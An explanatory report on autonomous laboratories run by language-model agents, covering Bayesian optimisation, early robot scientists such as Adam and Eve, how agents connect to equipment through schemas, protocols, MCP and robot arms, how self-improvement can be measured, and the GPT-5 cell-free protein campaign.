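# Language models in robotic laboratories, and research systems that improve their own methods

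## What an autonomous laboratory is, and what it could improve about itself

In an autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, while people play a reduced role. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use such laboratories to look for better reaction conditions, new materials and drug candidates. For most of the field's history, the software was a statistical program or a set of logical rules, built for one kind of problem. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to choose experiments. These programs learn from large collections of text and can read papers, write instructions for instruments and interpret results. A language model is called an agent when it works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reading their output. Some recent agents keep the programs and notes they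 write so that later projects can reuse them. Whether a laboratory with such an agent gets better at research in general, or only at its current problem, depends on what changes from one project to the next.

### The closed loop and the parts that run it

Suppose a chemist wants to find the recipe for a reaction that has the lowest ingredient cost per gram of product. The chemist will consider four catalysts, five solvents, ten temperatures and ten amounts of catalyst, which makes 2,000 possible recipes. At eight reactions a day, trying them all would take 250 days.

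An autonomous laboratory tries a small fraction of the possible recipes. In the design step, software proposes eight recipes. In the making step, a robot dispenses the liquids into vials and a heater brings them to temperature. In the testing step, an instrument measures how much product each vial contains. In the analysis step, software converts the readings into costs, revises its estimate of how cost depends on the ingredients, and proposes the next eight recipes. This is a closed loop because the results of one round determine the next. *ChemOS* (2020), a paper on software for such laboratories, contrasts this with combinatorial chemistry, in which researchers design the whole campaign before the first experiment.

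Ross King, a roboticist and computer scientist who led the work on two of the earliest such systems, divides the cycle more finely in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). In his scheme, the laboratory represents what it knows, selects an experiment, translates the selection into a protocol that machines can execute, runs it, collects and analyses the data, updates its model and repeats. The translation step is easy to overlook, but a recipe that calls for a smaller volume than the robot can dispense fails there, even when the chemistry is sound.

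In a laboratory built around a language model, the model proposes experiments and reads results. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The model acts through a harness, which consists of programs, tools, instructions and memory. Orchestration software schedules the instruments and robots, routes samples between them and collects the data. The instruments heat, mix and measure, and the robots carry and dispense materials. People load materials, clear faults and usually decide what the laboratory is for.

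Any of these can be responsible for a result. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that researchers should study the whole configuration of model, harness, environment and the person or institution that delegates the work. They point to coding agents, where redesigning the set of commands changes what an agent achieves with the same underlying model. If a laboratory's success rate doubles after an upgrade, the cause may therefore be a better model, a better harness or a better pipette.

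### Bayesian optimisation

The standard statistical method for the design step is Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each measurement is expensive and no known formula links recipe to result. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as fitting a probabilistic model, the surrogate, to the results so far. For each untried recipe *x*, the surrogate gives a predicted value μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which measures the prediction's uncertainty. An acquisition function combines these into a score, and the laboratory next tests the recipe with the best score. When the aim is a low cost, one common score is μ(*x*) − κσ(*x*), where lower is better and the number κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a recipe's favour. Suppose recipe A has a predicted cost of $10 per gram with a standard deviation of $1, and recipe B has a predicted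 cost of $12 with a standard deviation of $4. With κ = 1 the scores are 9 and 8, so the laboratory tries B, which has the higher predicted cost but might turn out much cheaper. With κ = 0 it would try A, and would tend to keep testing recipes close to the best one it already knew. After each result, the program refits the surrogate and scores the remaining recipes again.

### From Adam to Coscientist

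Closed loops are decades older than language models. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, date the first closed loop for chemical separation to 1982, when a system adjusted its own solvent mixture to separate organic compounds. In 1988 another group described a system that used a robotic arm and a spectrophotometer to optimise reactions between phosphotungstic acid and various drug molecules.

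Adam, a "robot scientist" that King's group commissioned at Aberystwyth University at the end of 2005, tested explanations rather than tuning conditions as those earlier machines had. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but did not know which genes encoded them. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010), Adam's software searched other organisms for genes with the known function and looked for similar sequences in yeast. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict which nutrients should change the growth of a strain lacking the suspected gene. Three robotic arms served the instruments that grew and measured the strains. The system could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically running for four days, and people only had to supply yeast strains and consumables.

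Adam's software produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 of them. The abstract of *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper that announced the result, states that manual experiments confirmed Adam's conclusions. In a fuller account, Sparkes and colleagues make a narrower claim, that manual experiments verified three of the conclusions and a literature search found evidence for six more. They also describe a mistake about a gene that encodes part of a protein kinase, a regulatory protein. Growth measurements with 11 nutrients fitted the hypothesis that this gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, but the kinase could produce the same growth pattern (the gene's product may conceivably do both jobs). Adam's model of metabolism contained no kinases, so its hypotheses could not include this explanation, and more rounds of the same loop would hardly have helped.

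Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs against tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve worked in three modes, which were screening a library of compounds, retesting the promising ones, and running learning cycles. In these cycles, a statistical model predicted each compound's activity from its structure, and the software prioritised compounds with high predicted activity and high uncertainty, much as an acquisition function does. King regards Eve as the direct ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories and Adam as the ancestor of machines that reason from hypotheses.

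Only some of Eve's results came from physically running its learning loop. In that trial, Eve screened 4,800 compounds and then tested three rounds of 96. The evidence that selective testing saves money came mainly from simulations, in which Williams and colleagues replayed the software's choices against the results of a complete screen of about 14,400 compounds. In one simulation, the cheapest policy was to test between a third and a half of the library. Eve's best-known finding, that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*, came from exhaustive screening and retesting of existing drugs, without the learning cycles.

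By 2020 laboratories driven by Bayesian optimisation could run for days. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues had a robot move around a laboratory and operate its instruments, in effect automating the researcher. Over eight days it performed 688 experiments, searching across ten variables for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. The best mixtures were six times as active as the starting formulations. Tobias and Wahab note that the search program used only the measurements and no chemical theory.

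Language models added the knowledge of chemistry that such programs lacked and let people operate equipment with requests in plain English. Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) presented in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a planner with four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up documentation and perform an experiment. When asked to carry out two standard carbon-coupling reactions with the stock solutions provided, the agent looked up conditions, calculated volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program used the wrong command name for the heater, which the agent corrected after consulting the robot's documentation. Chemical analysis then found both expected products. People carried the plates between machines but made none of the decisions. In another test, the agent's code ran successfully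 at Emerald Cloud Lab, an automated laboratory that accepts experiments over the internet, but an air bubble still entered the instrument with the sample.

ChemCrow, from the same year, connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChemCrow planned and ran the syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts on RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated synthesis platform. The platform often rejected the first version of a procedure for faults such as too little solvent, and ChemCrow revised it until it passed. Bran and colleagues concede that a person with access to the same tools would probably have got the same result. The advance was that one general program chose and combined the tools. Both systems ran on a model released in March 2023, so their mistakes are poor evidence about what current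 models get wrong.

### Automation, autonomy and self-improvement

A liquid handler that follows a fixed script is automated, and it fills 96 wells the same way whatever the last plate showed. *The Alchemist, the Scientist, and the Robot* (2025), a review of polymer research, distinguishes standard automation, which follows a static protocol, from a self-driving laboratory, which changes its workflow in response to results.

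Autonomy concerns how much the software decides. Tobias and Wahab favour a scale that grades hardware and software separately. The software grade depends on who sets the search space (the range of variables and values under consideration) and who picks the experiments within it. In the recipe example, the chemist set the space by naming four catalysts and five solvents, and the software picked the recipes. A system that decided to try a sixth solvent would rank higher.

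Published rankings sometimes differ. Tobias and Wahab place the mobile robotic chemist at level 3 of 5, the lowest that qualifies as a self-driving laboratory, whereas *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* (2025) puts it at level 4. King, whose scale runs from 0 to 5, insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability. A laboratory at his level 3, which runs a closed loop on a question set by people, may make an important discovery, while one at level 5 may produce trivial or incorrect work without human help.

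Self-improvement means the system changes how it works. Autonomy scales grade how much people intervene, so they do not measure self-improvement. A laboratory could choose and run every experiment without human help and still run its hundredth campaign exactly as it ran its first. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of existing laboratories, which tune experimental settings but do not get better at handling equipment with practice.

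### What a research system can improve

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a compact way to describe improvement of any kind:

X<sub>k+1</sub> = I<sub>k</sub>(X<sub>k</sub>; Φ<sub>k</sub>)

Here X is the thing that changes, k counts the rounds, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the procedure that proposes changes, evaluates them and decides which to keep. In the search for a cheap recipe, X is the recipe, Φ is the measured cost and I is the Bayesian optimiser. For this report, the identity of X matters most.

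| What changes | In the recipe example | What the next campaign inherits |
|---|---|---|
| The solution to the current problem | The cost falls from $15 to $8 per gram | A recipe, useful only to someone who wants the same product |
| Stored experience | The agent saves its results and a note that one solvent evaporates during dispensing | Records to consult |
| The harness | The agent writes and tests a program that corrects for evaporation | A new tool for the same model |
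| The weights | Training on past campaigns alters the model | A different model |
| The improvement procedure | The system changes how it selects notes, tests new programs or picks training data | A different way of producing later improvements |

The boundary between stored experience and harness is partly conventional. Liu and colleagues count memory as part of the harness. A skill store, which is a saved collection of programs, instructions and measurements that an agent reuses in later runs, belongs in both rows of the table. The separation is still useful because an agent can accumulate records for years while the programs that use them stay the same. Liu and colleagues also list the environment as something that can improve. In software, an agent can generate new practice tasks for itself, but improving the environment in a physical laboratory often requires buying an instrument.

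Better results within one campaign do not count as self-improvement in this sense. When the cost falls from $15 to $8 per gram, the recipe has improved, but the optimiser still works the same way. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (2024) describes the most autonomous laboratories as retraining their model between experiments, but that model covers only one reaction. For an unrelated reaction, the laboratory starts again with an empty surrogate and the same acquisition function. Coscientist's corrected heater command does not count either, because none of the planner's four commands saved the lesson for later, so a new run could repeat the error.

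The *Embodied Science Agents* system shows how the two can occur together. Over 15 rounds, Chen and colleagues' laboratory raised the clarity of dye-polluted water, measured as the share of light passing through it, from 82% to 99.7%. The system's agent also consults a memory of past experiments when it plans. The rise in clarity is evidence that the search worked, but it doesn't show whether the memory helped. One way to test that would be to have the laboratory attempt a new task once with the memory and once without it.

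A laboratory that needs fewer experiments in each successive campaign isn't necessarily improving its own methods. Suppose it needs 40 experiments to find a good recipe for one reaction, 30 for the next and 20 for a third. Its saved notes may be helping, but the third reaction may also have been easy, an engineer may have rewritten the instructions between campaigns, or a supplier may have replaced the language model with a newer one. Even if the notes explain the improvement, the procedure for taking and using them may have stayed the same throughout.

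Recursive self-improvement also requires that what a system gains in one round help it make the next gain. In the notation above, the improver I itself changes. Liu and colleagues stress that a system can keep producing better agents with a fixed update strategy, and that such gains do not show that its ability to improve has grown. A direct test would start the old and new improvement procedures from the same agent, give them the same number of experiments and the same computing budget, and compare how much each one improves the agent. Few such tests would be quick or inexpensive at a laboratory bench, where every trial uses time and material.

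### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of what we know about autonomous laboratories comes from campaign reports, in which the builders describe their system working on real samples. Zhu and Cai, who sort evidence about agents by the claims it can support, hold that a controlled physical experiment can establish feasibility and measured behaviour in the apparatus described. It provides much less evidence about long unattended operation, rare hazards or transfer to other instruments. When a company reports on its own product, readers often cannot tell how many attempts failed. Many campaigns also lack a comparison with another method. The mobile robot's sixfold gain, for example, is measured against the start of its own search, so it doesn't show how much a chemist or a random search would have gained from the same 688 experiments.

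A controlled comparison fills that gap by giving two methods the same task and budget. Boiko and colleagues did this when they had GPT-4 and a Bayesian optimiser choose reaction conditions from published datasets that already held the yield of every combination. Replaying old data tests only the choice of experiments, because no robot carries them out. There is also a risk that a language model saw the datasets in training, and Boiko and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 had.

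A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures how often a system succeeds, which can't be determined from one successful campaign. Zhu and Cai cite a test of customer-service agents in which systems that sometimes completed a task did much worse when they had to complete it on every repeated attempt. A benchmark score applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and may not hold if the equipment changes.

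Researchers outside a project sometimes re-analyze its data to check whether the conclusions follow, as chemists did with A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for inorganic powders. Such a re-analysis can overturn a claim without new experiments, but it cannot show how the system would perform on another run. In field reports, the people who run laboratories describe what breaks and what takes up their time. These reports are useful for finding obstacles that published campaigns leave out, but they are poor evidence of how common those obstacles are, because the laboratories they come from are not a representative sample.

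Forecasts calculate what would follow from assumptions about quantities such as how fast experiments run or how quickly models improve, and they can show which assumption matters most. If a growth experiment takes four days, as Adam's typically did, faster reasoning alone cannot produce the result sooner, and a forecast can calculate how much that delay slows the work that depends on it. The accuracy of the forecast is limited by the quality of the measurements behind its inputs.

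## How language models are connected to laboratory equipment

A language model produces text, while a pump or heater responds only to commands in a format set by its manufacturer. Laboratories connect the two in four main ways. The model can fill in a form that describes an experiment, write a protocol or program, call functions in the laboratory's software, or direct a robot arm that uses equipment built for people. These designs differ in how much the model decides and in what can stop a bad decision before the equipment carries it out. Systems often combine them.

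If a chemist types "mix these three reagents in 96 wells", the request doesn't specify the volumes, the mixing time or speed, or whether every well should receive the same mixture. A person or the software has to decide these details before a robot can start.

| Design | What the model decides | What people fix beforehand | What catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in a schema | Values, such as the volume of each reagent in each well | The form, its limits and the protocols that carry it out | A program that rejects invalid entries |
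| Writes protocols or code | The steps, their order and their settings | The commands the equipment accepts | Error messages, self-checks, simulation and human review |
| Works through orchestration software | Which tasks to combine and which tools to call | The tools, device descriptions and permissions | The software's validation and an approval step |
| Directs a robot arm | Which objects to handle, and how | Movement skills and safety limits | Cameras and sensors, often during the action itself |

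### Filling in a schema

A schema is a machine-readable description of what a valid experiment must contain. For the 96-well request, it might require a volume of each reagent for each well, with a minimum of 5 microlitres because the robot cannot dispense less, and limit the total to what a well can hold. The model supplies the values, and a program rejects any set that breaks a rule. Protocols that people wrote and tested earlier then select the pipettes, sequence the transfers and run the mixer. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a schema when GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory.

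When a language model controls equipment by filling in a form, it cannot add an unsafe heating step if the form has no field for heating. It can still enter 50 microlitres where the chemist wanted 5, or swap two reagents, because the form accepts those entries as well as the correct ones.

CLAIRify, an early tool for chemistry robots, gave a language model a template to complete and then revise. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLabs* that a model may still get the finished instrument file wrong after several revisions. Long files also make this approach expensive, because the model has to generate every line.

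### Writing protocols and instrument code

A model has more freedom when it writes the sequence of steps itself, using any commands the equipment's programming interface accepts. Coscientist worked this way, and its mistake with the heater was easy to find because the command it wrote did not exist. Adding the reagents in the wrong order is a harder mistake to find because the program still runs without an error message.

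Builders therefore often put a review step between the code and the hardware. Berkeley Lab, a US government research centre, does this with Osprey, its software for running agents at large scientific facilities. The agent writes a plan that operators can inspect before any commands reach the accelerator. In one demonstration, the agent looked up the range of past settings and wrote a script to measure how the gap in a magnetic device affected the size of the electron beam. It then varied the gap over 30 points in both directions, taking five measurements at each point.

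### AutoLabs

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, writes protocols for Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in arrays of vials. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), planning an experiment for this robot can take weeks because the scientist who knows the chemistry and the engineer who knows the machine are different people.

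In AutoLabs, the user talks to a supervisor agent, which delegates to five others. One clarifies the request, one calculates chemical amounts, one assigns chemicals to vials, one plans operations such as heating and stirring, and one writes the final steps. The team began with a single agent, but lead developer Gihan Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, that the model lost track of its instructions as conversations grew longer. Each specialised agent now starts its task from its own instructions.

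For the 96-well request, the clarifying agent would ask for the missing details. Suppose the chemist wants 200 microlitres of each reagent in every well, mixed for ten minutes. The total is 600 microlitres per well. The instructions that Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *AutoLabs*, give their supervisor agent allow four array sizes, one of which has eight rows of twelve 1.2-millilitre vials, so the mixture fits. In the command format from those instructions, the protocol would look roughly like this:

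```
Add reagent A (uL) to vials in Plate 1 {A1: 200, A2: 200, ... H12: 200}
Add reagent B (uL) to vials in Plate 1 {A1: 200, A2: 200, ... H12: 200}
Add reagent C (uL) to vials in Plate 1 {A1: 200, A2: 200, ... H12: 200}
Set Cap vials in Plate 1 {...}
Set VortexRate in vials in Plate 1 {A1: 800, A2: 800, ... H12: 800}
Set Delay to 10 min in vials in Plate 1 {...}
Set VortexRate in vials in Plate 1 {A1: 0, A2: 0, ... H12: 0}
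```

After the self-checks, the user chooses hardware options such as the size of the pipette tip. An ordinary program with fixed rules then converts the steps into the file format that Big Kahuna reads, and a person checks the result. The robot's own software turns each line into movements. The three "Add" lines alone describe 288 additions of liquid, and for each one the robot draws up a reagent, moves to a vial and dispenses it.

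The language model does most of the checking. In guided self-checks, it checks the protocol once for each of seven kinds of mistake, such as inconsistent units, the wrong array for the vial size or too short a delay for heating. In unguided self-checks, a model reads the whole conversation, looks for any mistake and revises the steps up to five times. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that written instructions, unlike a formal schema, cannot guarantee that a protocol respects the robot's limits. They use fixed rules for the file conversion because those rules produced the files without error.

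#### How well it did

Panapitiya and colleagues tested AutoLabs on five requests and wrote correct protocols of 6 to 21 steps for comparison. The easiest request was for eight samples of naphthalene in methanol. The hardest was to react acetic acid with four alcohols for six different lengths of time, which required timers and a second plate. The team compared 20 configurations, running each ten times. They varied the number of agents, the calculation tools, the self-checks and the model, which was either GPT-4o or o3-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering. Whenever an agent asked a question, it received a standard reply telling it to use its best judgment.

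One score, F1, measures whether the protocol has the right steps. It combines precision P, the share of the agent's steps that appear in the correct protocol, with recall R, the share of the correct steps that the agent included:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect protocol scores 1 on one measure. The other measure is the error in the amounts of chemicals, calculated as the root-mean-square difference between the generated and correct amounts, divided by the range of the correct amounts. If the correct amounts range from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, a score of 0.03 means a typical error of 30 microlitres.

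Several agents, all using o3-mini, with calculation tools and guided checks, had the lowest error in amounts, about 0.03. A single agent with the same model, tools and checks had the best F1 score, about 0.87. The choice of model mattered most. Moving from GPT-4o to o3-mini cut the error in amounts by 75% with one agent and 83% with several. In one request, GPT-4o treated an additive supplied as a 1% solution as the pure chemical.

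Other features had mixed effects. One calculation tool returned the wrong concentration because the agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". Unguided checks cut errors in amounts by at least 37%, but they also split single additions of water into several. The checker was always o3-mini, so part of that reduction may come from using a better model. Examples of similar past protocols helped one configuration and made another worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, so the error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

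Agents also tended to leave out steps that the request didn't mention. They omitted a necessary cooling step about half the time when the user hadn't asked for it, but almost never when the user had. Such omissions may continue even if agents get better at arithmetic, because the missing information is often a habit that the laboratory hasn't written down.

#### What the expert corrected and missed

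Three data scientists and software engineers from the team also tried the system, answering the agent's questions without correcting its mistakes. On the easier experiments, their protocols were less accurate than those produced with the automatic reply. Heather Job, the engineer who operates Big Kahuna, could correct the agent and got better scores on most experiments. Job had it account for the densities of liquids, add a solid before the liquids, and remove a delay that made the timers useless.

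Job still missed some errors, including an omitted stirring command and caps assigned to the wrong plate. Job had designed the five test experiments, so an expert who knew them less well might have missed more. A program could check many of these details, for instance by rejecting any heating step without a stirring rate.

The robot's software accepted every file for the four simpler experiments and occasionally had trouble with files for the fifth. The protocols from Job's sessions all ran in simulation, with the arms still, and the team physically ran the two simplest. Panapitiya says in PNNL's announcement that AutoLabs translated the descriptions successfully in every instance. The paper doesn't support a claim that strong, since a file can load without errors and still omit the stirring.

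### Orchestration software and the Model Context Protocol

Many automated laboratories already run on orchestration software. An agent that controls equipment through this software can use its safeguards and its record of what each device can do. Agents often connect to the software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to other programs.

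With MCP, a program called a server connects the application running the model to the equipment or data. The server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs, and the application passes this list to the model. To start a mixer, for example, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives the speed and duration. The application sends the request to the server, which runs the corresponding code and returns the result or an error message. The model uses this reply to choose its next step. A server can also offer resources, such as manuals and files, for the model to read.

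A laboratory can write an MCP server once and use it with any compatible model. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes TEM Agent, which uses MCP to connect Claude Sonnet 4.5 to an electron microscope and its software without specially training the model. InstrMCP applies the same standard to other laboratory instruments. MCP only standardises the messages. If a server offers a tool that sets a heater to any temperature, MCP does not check whether a requested temperature is safe, so the server or the equipment behind it has to enforce any limit.

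#### The agent in the Experiment Orchestration System

In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) built an agent into the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Its MCP server has more than 40 tools for creating protocols, running and monitoring experiments, operating devices and analysing data. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6.

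When a scientist describes an experiment, EOS gives the agent the specifications of the available devices and tasks, including the permitted range of each setting. The agent writes the protocol as structured text that defines a graph of tasks, with arrows showing which tasks must finish before others can start. For the 96-well request, the graph might run from fetching a plate to dispensing, mixing and returning the plate. A validation program then checks that the devices exist, that the dependencies contain no loops, and that settings have the right units and are within their limits. It returns all the errors together, and the agent revises the protocol until it passes or reaches a maximum number of steps.

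The scientist sees the protocol as a diagram and can edit it directly. The agent can read information without approval, but it needs the scientist's approval for any operation that changes something, such as submitting an experiment. When a request is ambiguous, the agent can ask up to ten questions with suggested answers.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the agent in three simulated laboratories, with most trials in one that mixes colours. For one prompt, the agent had to create a campaign to search for a target colour by varying ten settings, and it succeeded without corrections in 33 of 35 attempts. It also succeeded in all 30 attempts at three other colour-mixing prompts, one of which required two mixtures in parallel, bringing the total to 63 of 65 (97%). The average campaign took three minutes to write and cost $0.50 in model use.

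One of the two failures was a missing line of code. In the other, the agent tried to mix colours before fetching a beaker. Attempts at the campaign prompt averaged only 0.1 validation corrections, so most of the success there came from the model and the information it received at the start. Attempts at a longer protocol for crystallising pharmaceutical compounds averaged one correction.

The crystallisation protocol came from a real platform at the University of British Columbia. Angelopoulos and colleagues described the platform to EOS as a list of devices and tasks. The agent wrote correct protocols for two simpler processes on its first attempt. For the full campaign of 15 tasks, it optimised only the yield, although the original also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. It also varied the shaking speed, which the original kept constant. The prompt had not specified the other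 objectives or a constant shaking speed, and the agent identified the missing objectives when it could ask questions.

In the third laboratory, the agent had to weigh a vial, and the researchers added irrelevant equipment such as a centrifuge and a pH meter. The agent chose the right devices and tasks in all ten attempts. The researchers counted these protocols as correct but reported that the agent had assumed the balance didn't need zeroing. Its validation program could not detect this because none of its rules required zeroing.

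Angelopoulos and colleagues calculated that a user who makes no mistakes would need at least 3,800 clicks and keystrokes for the crystallisation protocol by hand, and at least 140 with the agent. Weighing the vial would take at least 750 by hand and 84 with the agent. The researchers have not yet run a formal study with laboratory scientists. Every test was simulated, so the 97% figure measures how well the agent writes protocols for colour mixing and doesn't account for spills, blocked pipettes or failing motors.

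#### The AI X-ray scientist

The AI X-ray scientist, which Arun Bansil of Northeastern University and colleagues presented in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026, uses an off-the-shelf language model to align a crystal in an X-ray beam. Researchers need to know the crystal's exact orientation before they can interpret how it scatters X-rays, and finding it uses up scarce time at X-ray facilities. A test of the system at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California included a failing motor.

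According to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026), the agent chose which tools to use, sent commands to the instrument, analysed the resulting patterns and determined the orientation. When a motor that positions the sample behaved unexpectedly, the agent detected this, changed its approach and used what it had learned in later steps. A fixed alignment script might have stopped or produced a wrong answer. But the evidence is narrow, as *AutoXRD* (2026), a paper on a different agent for X-ray analysis, lists the test as one alignment task with 22 runs across three language models. Reusing a workaround within one session also doesn't count as self-improvement, and neither does Coscientist's corrected heater command.

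### Directing a robot arm

Many laboratory instruments have no programming interface, or one that only the maker's software can use. A robot arm can operate these instruments as a person would, by opening doors, turning knobs and pressing buttons, so the laboratory doesn't have to replace them. Burger and colleagues' mobile robot operated instruments this way in 2020, although a statistical program rather than a language model chose its experiments.

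The language model first breaks the request into actions. For the 96-well plate, these might be to find the plate, pick up a pipette, draw up the first reagent and dispense it into well A1. The model usually chooses from a fixed set of skills that engineers have programmed, such as grasping and pouring. Perception software locates the objects in camera images, and a planning program then works out how to move the arm's joints without hitting anything. A vision-language-action model handles more of these steps by turning images and instructions directly into movements.

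ORGANA, a robotic assistant from the University of Toronto, uses the approach in which planning is separate. Panapitiya and colleagues describe how it uses language models to interpret tasks and cameras to monitor experiments, and how it schedules several experiments at once. Its developers demonstrated it on solubility tests and electrochemical measurements.

A robotic arm can fail in ways that checking the written plan won't reveal. A plate may be a few millimetres out of place, or a vial may still have its cap on. The system has to detect these problems with its cameras and sensors, sometimes after the liquid has spilled. Limits on speed, force and reach can prevent damage, but they won't keep the sample from being lost. An arm would also be slow to fill 96 wells one at a time, so a laboratory that does this often has good reason to buy a liquid handler.

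### Making protocols portable with XDL and SiLA

A protocol written for Big Kahuna won't run on another maker's robot, even if both can add, heat and stir. Chemical description languages address this by describing the procedure without reference to a particular machine. XDL, from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, describes a synthesis as a list of reagents, equipment and steps such as adding, heating and filtering. Software for each platform translates those steps into the movements of its own pumps and valves. XDL also gives language models a limited vocabulary to write in, and CLAIRify used it for its output.

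SiLA (Standardization in Lab Automation) works closer to the instruments. In its current version, SiLA 2, each device describes its commands and readings in a common format, so control software can discover and use them without a custom driver. ChemOS 2.0, a successor to the 2020 ChemOS software, uses SiLA 2 for communication between its parts. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that scientists still have to write Python code to combine these commands into a multistep protocol.

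XDL, SiLA and MCP can therefore work together. A model could use an MCP tool to submit a procedure in XDL, and the laboratory's software could carry it out by sending SiLA commands to the instruments. None of them guarantees that a procedure will give the same result in another laboratory, because two heaters may take different times to reach 80 °C and two pipettes may differ in accuracy at 5 microlitres. AutoLabs also uses general commands for its steps. Its developers expect that changing the instructions and output format would adapt it to other robots, but so far they have tested it only on Big Kahuna.

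### Tight constraints and open ones

Tight constraints make routine work reliable because they leave fewer ways to go wrong, but they also stop an agent from using methods that the designers left out. For example, PNNL lists filtering among Big Kahuna's capabilities, but the list of robot commands in the AutoLabs preprint doesn't include it. An agent that kept to the list could not filter a sample until an engineer added a command for it, even if the agent correctly concluded that the experiment needed filtering.

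Some systems let the user choose how much freedom to give the agent. *EAA* (2026) presents agents for X-ray facilities that can either direct a whole procedure or answer small questions within a fixed routine, such as whether an image shows the right feature. A laboratory could let the agent direct the work while developing a procedure, then use a fixed routine to repeat it hundreds of times. EOS instead lets an agent arrange approved tasks in new ways but does not let it exceed the limits of each task.

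The choice also affects what a laboratory could improve about itself. An agent that can write and save a tested filtering program can extend its own harness. One that can only fill in a form may choose better values with experience, but people have to add any new operation. Open designs need checks on whatever the agent creates, which can be harder than checking a form. The EOS validation program checks the structured text of a protocol but not the Python code that the agent writes for the optimiser, which is where the line of code was missing.

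## Research campaigns on real laboratory robots

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported a six-month campaign in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots in Boston carried them out. The model could do little more than fill in a form, but its cheapest recipe made a test protein for 40% less per gram than the previous record. During the same six months people improved the ingredients and gave the model more information, so GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the 40% reduction. In a chemistry campaign published that June, a later model chose both the idea to test and the experiments.

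### Making protein without living cells

Manufacturers usually make a protein such as insulin by putting its gene into living cells and growing them. In cell-free protein synthesis, technicians instead break open bacteria (in this case *E. coli*) and keep the liquid extract, which still contains the machinery that reads genes and assembles proteins. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, amino acids to build it from, an energy source, salts, and a buffer to keep the acidity steady. Researchers use the method to make trial versions of antibodies and enzymes quickly.

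The titre of a reaction is the number of grams of protein it makes per litre. Its specific cost is the price of a litre of ingredients divided by the titre, so a recipe can improve by costing less per litre, making more protein, or both.

The record that GPT-5 had to beat came from Michael Jewett's laboratory. In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) tested 1,231 recipes in about 175 hours of laboratory work. They chose the recipes with standard statistical designs, a machine-learning program and their own expertise. The search is hard because the ingredients interact. When the team added common ingredients to its simplest recipe one at a time, many did not improve the yield, and the large gains came from changing several together.

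The best recipe from Olsen and colleagues produced 2.4 grams per litre of superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), whose green glow makes it easy to measure. They aimed to reduce the cost of the reagents, meaning everything except the extract and the DNA, and brought it down to about $60 per gram of protein. By then, extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the total cost. The OpenAI and Ginkgo team, Smith, Wong and colleagues, aimed to minimise total cost instead in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The earlier record for total cost was $698 per gram.

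### What GPT-5 could put in a well

Each experiment was a 20-microlitre reaction in one well of a 384-well plate. A plate held up to 78 recipes with four copies of each, plus controls and known amounts of sfGFP for converting brightness into grams.

GPT-5 described each plate in a structured file, and a schema checked the file before anything ran. Ginkgo's programmers had written the schema with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The schema checked the plate's layout and controls, the number of copies of each recipe, and whether every reagent was available and every volume was allowed. Ginkgo's code then converted valid files into instructions for Catalyst, the company's orchestration software.

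People had already decided what went into nearly half of each well:

| Volume in each well | Contents | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 µL | Base mixture of buffer, salts and amino acids | People |
| 2 µL | DNA | People |
| 5 µL | Cell extract | People |
| 11 µL | Further reagents and water | GPT-5 |

Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the published code for the schema, includes an example recipe that lists 16 reagents and water. The volumes range from 100 nanolitres of spermidine to 2,900 nanolitres of potassium glutamate and total exactly 11 microlitres. The list does not include extract or DNA.

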